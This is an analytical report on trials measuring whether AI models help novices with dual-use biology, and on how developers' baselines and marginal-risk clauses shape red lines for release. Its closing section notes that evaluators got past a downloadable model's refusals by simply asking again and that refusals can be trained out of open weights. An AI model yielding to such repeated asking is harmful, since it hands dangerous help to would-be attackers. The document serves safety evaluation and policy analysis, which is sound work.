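The first two sizeable uplift trials in biology appeared in January 2024 and tested only planning, with no laboratory work. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned the members of each group to answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4, its leading model at the time. GPT-4 raised accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was large enough to rule out chance, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

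*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND study, had small teams of researchers play attackers. Each team had up to seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to plan a biological attack with either the internet alone or the internet and a model. Experts then judged how workable the plans were. RAND concluded that the models available at the time did not measurably change the risk of such an attack.

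Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought both organisations might have overstated their results. RAND had tested whether people could write a plan, and OpenAI had tested whether they could find key information, but neither had tested whether anyone could carry out the work.

By 2025 models were beating virologists on the VCT, which was a reason to test again whether models help novices. Two trials of that year's models came out in February 2026. Novices did several times better with models than without in the trial where they worked on a computer, but not in the one where they worked in a laboratory.

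### A trial on the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices the kinds of questions used in biology benchmarks. Novices were people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The study was a joint project of SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers.

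Ten participants from fields such as English, philosophy and political science worked through six sets of multiple-choice and short written questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with and without models, so each person served as their own comparison, although the order was fixed instead of random. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. They did longer design and coding tasks, usually one each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most complex tasks.

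People without models searched the web with AI summaries switched off. People with models could consult several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and check one model's answers against another's.

In a study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with the internet alone answered about 5% of questions correctly, while novices with models answered over 17% correctly, after statistical adjustment. That is a large effect, whether expressed as a ratio of about three and a half or a difference of 12 to 13 percentage points, though novices with models still got most of the questions wrong. The paper reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. This interval is for an odds ratio, which is not quite a ratio of accuracies. Odds are successes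 divided by failures, so a person who gets 5% of questions right has odds of 5 to 95. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18%, which fits the study's adjusted results.

Novices did better with models on seven of the eight sets of tasks. On the VCT, they scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which has a similar format, they scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them. Novices with models beat experts without AI on both tests, where the experts averaged 22.2% and 31.0% respectively. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored higher than novices with models, 32.5% to 25.3%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may make the novices look somewhat better by comparison.

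Scale AI summed up the study by writing that hours with a model can, in some cases, approximate years of studying biology. That fairly describes some of these scores, but it is less convincing as a description of what the novices could now do, since such scores predict laboratory ability poorly even among experts.

Models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who used them. On LAB-Bench, a broad set of questions about biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%. The two were level on the pathogen test. The clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. This result deserves less weight than the others because a few participants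 had found questions from the exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

Part of the explanation seems to be that novices overruled correct answers from the models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and about half of the people with models expressed uncertainty when comparing different models' answers. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time.

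The small size of the first group limits how widely these findings apply. Its ten members produced the results on six of the eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. They answered many questions, so the study provides a good deal of evidence about how models help with different questions, but much less about how the help varies between people. Some participants also had experience in evaluating models or writing prompts, which would make them better than average at getting useful answers.

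### A trial in the laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) compared novices with and without a model on hands-on laboratory work. Earlier public studies of hands-on biology had ten participants or fewer. This team, mostly from the research nonprofit Active Site, recruited 153 adults around Boston through universities, social media, recruitment platforms and community events. Participants could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, a third from other technical fields, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere.

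An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 people to a model arm and 76 to an internet arm. Between late June and late August 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Both arms could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, and could read forums but not post on them. The model arm could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before being assigned to an arm.

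The five tasks tested ordinary laboratory skills that together stand in for the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus used cannot reproduce by itself. Participants received goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. Staff judged the results without knowing which arm a sample came from.

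The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people in the model arm did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so using models could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. If one more person had succeeded in the model arm and one fewer in the internet arm, the model arm would have had the higher success rate.

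Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | Model arm | Internet arm |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |

The model arm did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these gaps was statistically significant. The gap in growing cells came closest. If models made no difference, a gap at least that large in their favour would arise by chance about 6% of the time. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model arm and 63% of the other arm succeeded at this task, a gap that would arise by chance less than 3% of the time. This second comparison is suggestive at most, because it leaves out everyone who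 gave up and is one of many the researchers made. The model arm also finished growing cells about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues then looked for weaker signals in an unplanned analysis. They pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, ran from 0.74 to 2.62. They also divided the four tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps. A larger share of the model arm than of the other arm completed every step except the last step of assembling DNA. These 21 results are weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because people who are ahead at one step of a task start the next step ahead.

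The trial's weakness is its low statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of a given size if it is real). The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed than did. With only nine successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it is decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one.

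One of the trial's senior authors, writing for METR (2026), counts the internet arm's results as a finding in their own right. Experts used to disagree about how much a novice could do without AI. Now that the trial has measured this, a later finding of, say, 15 percentage points of uplift would be easier to interpret.

### Why the two results differ

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
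|---|---|---|
| People | 57 novices, of whom 10 covered six of the eight sets of tasks | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Baseline | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks | Up to 156 hours over eight weeks |
| Measure of success | Accuracy on questions and computer tasks | Completing three laboratory tasks |
| Without models | About 5% | 6.6% |
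| With models | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.63 to 6.87 (ratio of odds) | 0.24 to 2.62 (ratio of success rates) |

The choice of models explains little of the difference between the two trials. Both took place in 2025 and offered o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. Participants in the laboratory trial also had GPT-5 for about the last two weeks.

The results also conflict less than they appear to. The top of the laboratory trial's interval for its main outcome is a rise from 6.6% to about 17%, so the trial was too imprecise to rule out an effect nearly as large as the one Zhang and colleagues measured. The pooled estimate of 1.42 makes such an effect look unlikely, but that estimate describes a typical task, not the full sequence.

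The remaining gap probably comes from differences between the tasks. Each novice in the computer study received a complete question written by an expert and could pass it on to a model. Novices in the laboratory had only a goal and equipment, and had to work out what to ask. Hong and colleagues offer this difference as one reason benchmarks may overestimate how much novices gain.

The results also depend on how success was measured. The computer study scored each answer separately, whereas the laboratory study counted someone who grew cells perfectly but then failed to assemble the DNA as a failure. When the laboratory steps are scored separately, the results lean the same way as the computer study's, but much less strongly.

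One task in the computer study, a long exercise in designing virology experiments, produced a result similar to the laboratory one. Novices scored 53.4% with models and 58.2% without, a difference small enough to be chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the published paper on which the task was based, and they think this meant participants had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding information, and it disappears when the baseline already includes the right document. The evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task and some models refused to help with it.

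The participants' backgrounds may also have affected the results, though it is hard to say in which direction. Half of those in the laboratory came from biological sciences, while the ten who answered most of the computer questions came from outside science. The biology students had more knowledge to draw on, with or without a model. Hong and colleagues checked whether prior experience in biology changed the models' effect on growing cells and found no sign that it did, but a trial of this size could easily miss such a difference.

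### What the laboratory transcripts added

The trial did not show whether the models gave bad advice or the novices were unable to carry out good advice. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND then reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models frequently gave wrong advice.

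They concentrated on the DNA task, the only one in which the group with the model did worse. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set and a suitable method of joining them. Both choices depend on reading sequences and require no manual skill, so one would expect a model to help most here.

In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model arm who requested materials had asked for the correct ones. Only 12 completed the task, which suggested that the others had struggled with the hands-on work. But many had also requested incorrect materials, and their notebooks showed that they used those instead. Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified all 60 by what they had used in their final attempt. They found that 27 had used the wrong materials and another four had used the right materials with the wrong method. Of the remaining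 29, whose approach could have worked, 12 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 12 of 56, or 21%, in the original analysis.

As a rough estimate, if better advice had led all 60 to use a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task. That is 32% of the model arm, compared with 18% in the internet arm.

The true figure would probably have been lower. People who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, and therefore better at the lab work too. Counting only the final attempt can also misclassify someone as having chosen wrongly when they started with the right pieces, failed through clumsiness, and then switched to the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues themselves say the success rate could be as high as 41%, and acknowledge that nobody can know whether the people with a wrong approach would have failed anyway.

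Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handled badly written prompts much better. They infer that future trials could find greater uplift. That is reasonable, but the inference is based on the quality of the models' advice, and no novices used these newer models in the laboratory.

*BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) gives some reason for caution. It tests whether models can write a complete and workable plan for this general kind of laboratory work. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced an acceptable plan in 27% of attempts at the planning tasks, and it failed 14 of the 50 tasks even with ten attempts at each. Most failures were near-misses rather than gaps in basic knowledge, with errors that an experienced molecular biologist would routinely catch but most novices would probably miss. However,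 Hong and colleagues used a different, simplified task in their trial, and the newer models did improve on that task.

### Is hands-on know-how the barrier?

Many sceptics of AI uplift in biology point to tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up by doing the work. If laboratory success depends mainly on such knowledge, written advice can give only limited help. Some commentators thought the laboratory trial confirmed this.

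In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio and draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure correctly and recognise common failures in weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier, but argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only the basic skills.

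Two figures have been cited as evidence that ordinary people can learn laboratory skills: American students earned 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms. The figures show that laboratory competence is common, but they are weaker evidence that people can learn it alone, since nearly all of those students had teachers, equipment and somebody to ask.

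The laboratory trial is better evidence on that point because its participants had no teachers, and it partly supports each side. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, since it requires sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which people traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the internet arm managed it in eight weeks without AI, which fits the view of Jia and colleagues that people learn basic skills quickly. In both arms, over 80% of participants failed to assemble DNA, and the transcripts suggest that many in the model arm failed because of a wrong decision in planning.

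Of the 29 people with a workable approach, 17 still failed. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which suggests that they needed to watch somebody do the work. Over the eight weeks, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

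Lack of know-how was a barrier in this trial, but not the only one, and participants overcame some of it within weeks. How much it matters for a red line depends on how long the actor has, since someone with a year can practise for much longer than 156 hours. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Those parts of the work may require more of the judgement that Jia and colleagues concede takes years to develop.

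Automation could reduce the need for manual skill. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments and operate the instruments. The person making a request needs little practical expertise, but experts built and stocked the laboratory and stepped in when equipment failed. Its experiments so far have involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells or animals. Turner notes that the work does not show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

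### A gap with no laboratory in it

Manual skill does not fully explain the gap between models and their users, because a study of medical advice found that the gap can be very wide on tasks that need no such skill. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public written medical scenarios and asked what condition might be responsible and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned people to use one of three models or any other source they liked.

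Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used other sources. The models alone chose the right kind of care in 56.3% of cases on average, and their users did so in fewer than 44.2%, again no better than the comparison group.

The problem was in how users and models communicated. Users often left out details that the model needed, and when a model mentioned a relevant condition, they did not always include it in their answer. The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But none of the failure was due to poor manual skill, which supports the idea that novices in the laboratory also missed some of the models' knowledge because of how they asked for it.

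### What a benchmark score can tell us about uplift

In these trials, the relationship between a model's own score and the uplift it gave novices varied by task. On written biology questions, models that scored well alone also helped novices a great deal, though the novices usually scored lower than the models. On medical scenarios, models with excellent scores gave their users no measurable benefit. In the laboratory, models that beat most virologists on the VCT produced an effect too small for a trial of 153 people to detect reliably.

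Assembling DNA is the most instructive case because researchers have tested the same general skill in several ways. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on a benchmark of planning problems in this area. *LABBench2* (2026), a newer biology benchmark, reports that models have since passed human level on those problems, with some reservations about how the benchmark's makers tested the humans. In the trial, however, people with models did slightly worse on this task than people without them. It was the only task where models did not help, yet someone using the benchmark to predict where they would help novices most could easily have chosen it.

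A trial can also underestimate how much a model could help, because it measures only what its participants managed to get out of the model. METR warns in its account of the laboratory trial that people may achieve more in the real world. Forty per cent of the participants in the model arm never uploaded an image, although images can help a model to diagnose a failed experiment. Outside developers may also need months to build tools that make a new model more useful. However, the participants who used models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least, so more practice with models might not have changed much.

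Trial results also lag behind model releases. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running, and its results appeared six months after it ended. A developer about to release a model will therefore usually have benchmark scores for that model but trial results only for an older one. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the benchmarks that developers run in between. Finding people able to run such trials is harder than paying for them. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

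Even with regular trials, a developer would have to assume that uplift rises fairly steadily with scores. The transcripts suggest this assumption may be wrong, which is consistent with SecureBio's warning about sudden jumps in usefulness. Of the 60 people who started the DNA task in earnest, 31 ended with an approach that could not have worked, so a model that reliably got those early choices right could give many more novices a chance of finishing.

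## How does the choice of comparison change the answer?

The two biology trials of February 2026 compared people who had AI models with people who had the internet but no AI. If the researchers had given the second group a chatbot from the previous year instead, they would probably have measured less uplift from the same models.

Suppose that 10% of novices finish a task with a new model, while 2% would finish with the tools of 2021, 4% with today's search engines, and 8% with the developer's previous model. The developer's red line is a doubling of the success rate.

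| Baseline | Success with baseline | Success with new model | Difference | Ratio | Does it cross the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 5 | Yes |
| Today's search | 4% | 10% | 6 points | 2.5 | Yes |
| Previous model | 8% | 10% | 2 points | 1.25 | No |

The novices, the task and the new model are the same in every row, but the model crosses the line under two baselines and not under the third. The choice of baseline still matters if the line is stated as a difference. A line at 5 percentage points gives the same three results, while at 7 points the model crosses only when compared with the 2021 baseline.

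The baseline also affects how many people a trial needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 140 people in each group for the 2021 comparison, about 280 for today's search, and about 3,200 for the previous model. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 people in total. A trial of that size with last year's model as the baseline would usually find no significant difference even if the new model was better, and a developer could easily mistake that result for evidence that the new model adds no risk.

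### What each baseline is good for

Textbooks and ordinary web search are the oldest baseline. Anthropic used them in its 2023 policy, and its expert raters still do. Zhang and colleagues used a similar baseline, switching off AI summaries for the novices without models. With this baseline, researchers learn what AI adds to older ways of finding information, but not much about which AI is responsible, since a model from last year might do nearly as well. The result also depends on which older sources are included. Novices in the laboratory trial found YouTube so helpful that a comparison with textbooks alone would probably have exaggerated the uplift.

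Today's search engines are a different baseline because they now write AI answers. OpenAI uses a similar baseline in the lowest tier of its governance framework. The developer learns what a person gains by using the new model instead of a search engine, which is a realistic choice for most people. But a company that owns both the search engine and the model could be comparing the model partly with itself.

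Comparing with a fixed year measures how much AI has changed people's abilities since then. OpenAI uses 2021 for known weapons, and Anthropic's footnote on novel weapons uses 2023. The two-year gap matters because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, so a novice with 2023's AI models already has a chatbot.

Developers compare a new model with their previous ones to decide when to reassess risk, although none of the red lines for known weapons uses the developer's previous model as its baseline. OpenAI assesses every frontier model it plans to release, and it assesses an incremental update if the increase in capability is "unexpectedly significant". If it fine-tunes or compresses a model that is below the High threshold, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. Anthropic publishes an extra risk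 analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. These comparisons save work and show whether a release changes a judgement the developer has already made, but they can't show whether that judgement was right.

Comparing a model with rivals' models can show whether a person refused help by one company could get the same help from another. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews its safeguards, must consider other companies' models that have crossed a threshold, along with any public evidence of how those companies protect them. SecureBio made a simpler comparison in April 2026, when it tested GPT-5.5 before release alongside leading closed and downloadable models. OpenAI had switched off its biological content filter for the test, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but doesn't show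 what a customer could get from the finished product. A rival's model might be just as capable but refuse the customer's request.

The last baseline is the best model that anyone can download. Such models are called open-weight because the developer publishes the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. No company can ban a user who runs one privately, or recall a copy, so this baseline shows what a determined person could still get if every company with a closed model prevented all misuse of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made this comparison for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026).

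### How small steps add up

Suppose that 2% of novices can finish a task today, and that each of the next five releases makes them 1.25 times as likely to succeed as the one before. The success rate rises to 2.5%, 3.1%, 3.9%, 4.9% and then 6.1%, about three times the original rate (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05). If a developer's red line is a doubling of the previous model's success rate, none of these releases crosses it. The fourth would have crossed the line if the developer had kept the original 2% as its baseline.

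The five releases could also come from five companies. Each could truthfully report that its model was only 25% better than the best one already on sale, and no single company would be responsible for the tripling. Each figure is a correct estimate of what one release added, but the figures fail as warnings because the danger depends on the total.

Developers have some protection against small capability gains adding up unnoticed. OpenAI, for example, compares each new frontier model with the tools available in 2021, so gains can go unnoticed only across the updates between those models. It doesn't specify whether it compares each update with the last model it fully assessed or with the previous update, and gains could add up unnoticed only if it uses the previous update.

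Anthropic compares a new model with all the models it has analysed publicly. If it released several small improvements without analysing them, the gap between its newest model and the analysed ones would grow until it was significant enough to trigger a new analysis. But Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, and later models are then compared with those. This does no harm as long as each report judges all the remaining risk, not just the change since the last report. The policy requires this, since Anthropic must analyse the "absolute risk" left after its safeguards for each threat.

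If the baseline is today's search, it can change without anyone deciding to change it. In the first example, 4% of novices succeeded with search and 10% with the new model, a ratio of 2.5. If the search company upgrades its AI answers and 6% now succeed with search, the ratio falls to 1.7. The new model then drops below the line, although it is as helpful to a would-be attacker as before.

### What a fixed year solves and what it costs

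Using a fixed year as the baseline stops this drift. A model that has crossed the red line stays across it, whatever other companies release afterwards. Two developers that use the same year can compare their findings, and one developer can compare its findings on models tested three years apart.

The choice of baseline year is a judgement, and it can determine whether a model has reached the line. OpenAI's line for AI that speeds up AI research uses the company's own researchers in 2024 as its baseline. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, asked why the baseline should be 2024, since with a 2021 baseline OpenAI would already have been very close to the line when it published the framework in April 2025. There may be a good reason for the later year, since a line that a company has already reached gives no warning of the next step. But a developer that picks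 the year after seeing how its models perform can choose one that puts the line where it wants.

OpenAI's baseline of "tools available in 2021" is not quite the same as Google DeepMind's world "without generative AI", because OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, in 2021. The difference probably doesn't matter in practice, since GPT-3 would have given a novice little reliable help with biology.

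A larger problem is that researchers can no longer recruit a control group living in 2021. They can block chatbots and switch off AI summaries, but they can't remove the articles, videos and AI-written pages that have appeared online since, or undo what people have learned. A student who has spent three years asking chatbots to explain biology brings that knowledge into the control group, while people used to working with AI may do worse without it than their 2021 counterparts did. Researchers who study programmers have already run into this difficulty. The added knowledge would make uplift look too small and the reliance on AI would make it look too large, so it is hard to say which way a reconstructed 2021 group would skew the result.

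Researchers could measure the baseline once and reuse it. The best candidate is the internet arm of the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which 6.6% of novices completed the core laboratory tasks in 2025. Researchers could test later models on similar people with the same tasks and compare the results with that figure. This would halve the cost of each trial but lose the benefit of random assignment. If the new recruits were slightly more capable, or if somebody had posted advice on the tasks online, researchers would credit the model with an improvement it hadn't caused. The figure is also imprecise, because only five people in that arm completed the tasks.

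The other drawback of a fixed year is that it is a poorer guide to what a developer could achieve today by withholding a model. In the example, 10% of people would succeed with the new model and 2% would have succeeded in 2021, so the developer finds an uplift of 8 percentage points. If it withholds the new model but keeps selling the previous one, 8% will succeed using that, so withholding lowers the success rate by only 2 points. If it also withdraws the previous model, and the best downloadable model would let 6% succeed, the rate is lowered by 4 points. The developer can't remove all 8 points because it doesn't control everything that has changed since 2021.

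For the same reason, a line measured against a fixed year gradually stops distinguishing between models. The previous model in the example made novices four times as likely to succeed as they were in 2021, and the downloadable one made them three times as likely, so both have crossed a line set at double the 2021 likelihood. The line can still serve as an alarm, since the danger is real whichever model people use, but it is a poor basis for deciding between two ways of releasing the newest model.

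Developers therefore tend to separate the two decisions. Google DeepMind considers other public models only when it decides on release. OpenAI similarly uses 2021 as the baseline for its line and considers other companies' deployments as a factor when it judges its safeguards.

### What developers may do when a rival's model is already out

Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds to what other available models already pose. OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves to base arguments on it, but under different conditions.

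OpenAI considers the case in which another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. The release could greatly increase the risk in the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if three conditions hold:

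- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

This clause changes the safeguards but not the red line. OpenAI included the last condition to avoid a race to the bottom, but the condition is weak on its own. If the other developer has no safeguards, almost any safeguard is more protective. A second careful company with the same clause could then relax its safeguards too, and the least careful company would set the standard for everyone.

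The main limit on relaxing safeguards is the condition about overall risk, which depends on another unquantified comparison. In the example, a downloadable model lets 6% of novices succeed. If the new model were OpenAI's and it removed all the safeguards, 10% could succeed. OpenAI must judge whether the extra 4 percentage points would "meaningfully" increase the risk. The condition presumably compares the risk after the rival's release with the risk after OpenAI's own adjustment. If the baseline were the risk before the rival's release, OpenAI could hardly ever relax its safeguards.

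Anthropic relies more on procedure. It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". When Anthropic judges that the absolute risk across the industry is high, and justifies going ahead partly on marginal grounds, it must also describe in its Risk Report how its capabilities and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to alert the public and press for regulation.

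If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose some of the company's directors, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk others already pose.

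OpenAI requires a confirmed release by a less careful rival before it can use the argument, and it promises to stay more protective than that rival. Anthropic's rules include neither condition, but they offer more disclosure and give more people the power to refuse. An outsider could in principle check whether OpenAI keeps its promise, while Anthropic's rules mainly guarantee that outsiders will see the reasoning, minus any redactions.

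Anthropic has also made commitments that depend on competitors' good behaviour. If it is clearly in the lead, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, delaying if necessary. Both commitments apply only to models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a model that crossed only its biological lines wouldn't trigger them. A weaker commitment covers all the risks Anthropic prioritises. If a competitor adopts a significantly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but it won't necessarily delay development.

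### How far downloadable models trail closed ones

Arguments from marginal risk are strongest when the alternative is a downloadable model, which nobody can withdraw, so they depend heavily on how capable such models are. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far each leading downloadable model lagged by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

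Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap has grown by a day each day since, and will shrink again when somebody publishes a better model. Three earlier flagships began between 71 and 130 days behind. Raschka points out that closed developers may also have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026. For cybersecurity, Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the lag at six to seven months. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. That placed it between two OpenAI models from March and April, which scored 157 and 162, while the best closed models had reached 171.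 Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Barry's analysis also predates the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so it may already be somewhat out of date.

In July, AISI measured a cyber lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. The low end of the range came from short tasks that test one skill. The high end came from long simulated attacks on a network, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

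The choice of benchmark can change how far downloadable models appear to lag behind the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions but only four to six months on public ones. This may be because developers of downloadable models train more heavily on material resembling the public tests. If so, public benchmarks make these models look closer to the frontier than they are.

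None of these studies measured biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results. The lag in biology could be longer, for example if developers remove dangerous material from the training data before publishing a model. But even with a ten-month lag, downloadable models in December 2026 would match the closed models of February 2026, which are newer than those in either novice trial. If biology is anything like the other areas, a novice can now download a model at least as capable as those the participants used. In that case, withholding a new model would probably not prevent whatever uplift those trials measured.

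A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much less uplift a model gives. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since it began testing, in two closed models. A downloadable model from just before such a jump could be only a few months behind yet much less useful. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tasks. Raschka's general index had placed the same model just 95 days behind at release.

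### Should other models count as alternatives?

The best reason to include other available AI models in the comparison is that a developer should consider what its decision will change. If an equally capable model is freely available without safeguards, blocking biology questions on a new one does little to stop an attacker, who can use the other model. The filters also turn away students and researchers with legitimate questions.

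Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the less careful developers will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. For this reason, Anthropic dropped its earlier commitment to keep its own models' absolute risk acceptable regardless of what competitors did. It wrote in July 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. The argument assumes that the company making it would use its position better than its rivals would, which every company is inclined to believe about itself.

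In 2023, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline because two developers could cite each other's models to justify their next releases. Each may be right that its next release adds little danger, even though the two have together created that danger. More companies now have models near the frontier, so it is easier to find one to cite.

It also matters whether people can get the help from the alternatives. A rival's closed model with good filters is of little use to an attacker, however high its benchmark scores, and its developer can strengthen the filters or withdraw the model. A downloadable model is much more useful to an attacker. CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3's predecessor, blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those on the American models it used for comparison. AISI got past the occasional refusals of another downloadable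 model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, by asking again, and anyone with the weights can often train such refusals away. A fair comparison would therefore set the new model, with its safeguards in place, against what people could extract from the alternatives.

A developer shouldn't compare its model with one that doesn't exist yet. AISI regards the lag between closed models and downloadable equivalents as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar capabilities become available without the same safeguards. If a closed developer relaxed its safeguards because an equivalent would be downloadable in three to six months anyway, defenders would lose that time. The time is more useful if defenders can act within it, and in biology some of the work, such as stockpiling vaccines, takes much longer than six months.

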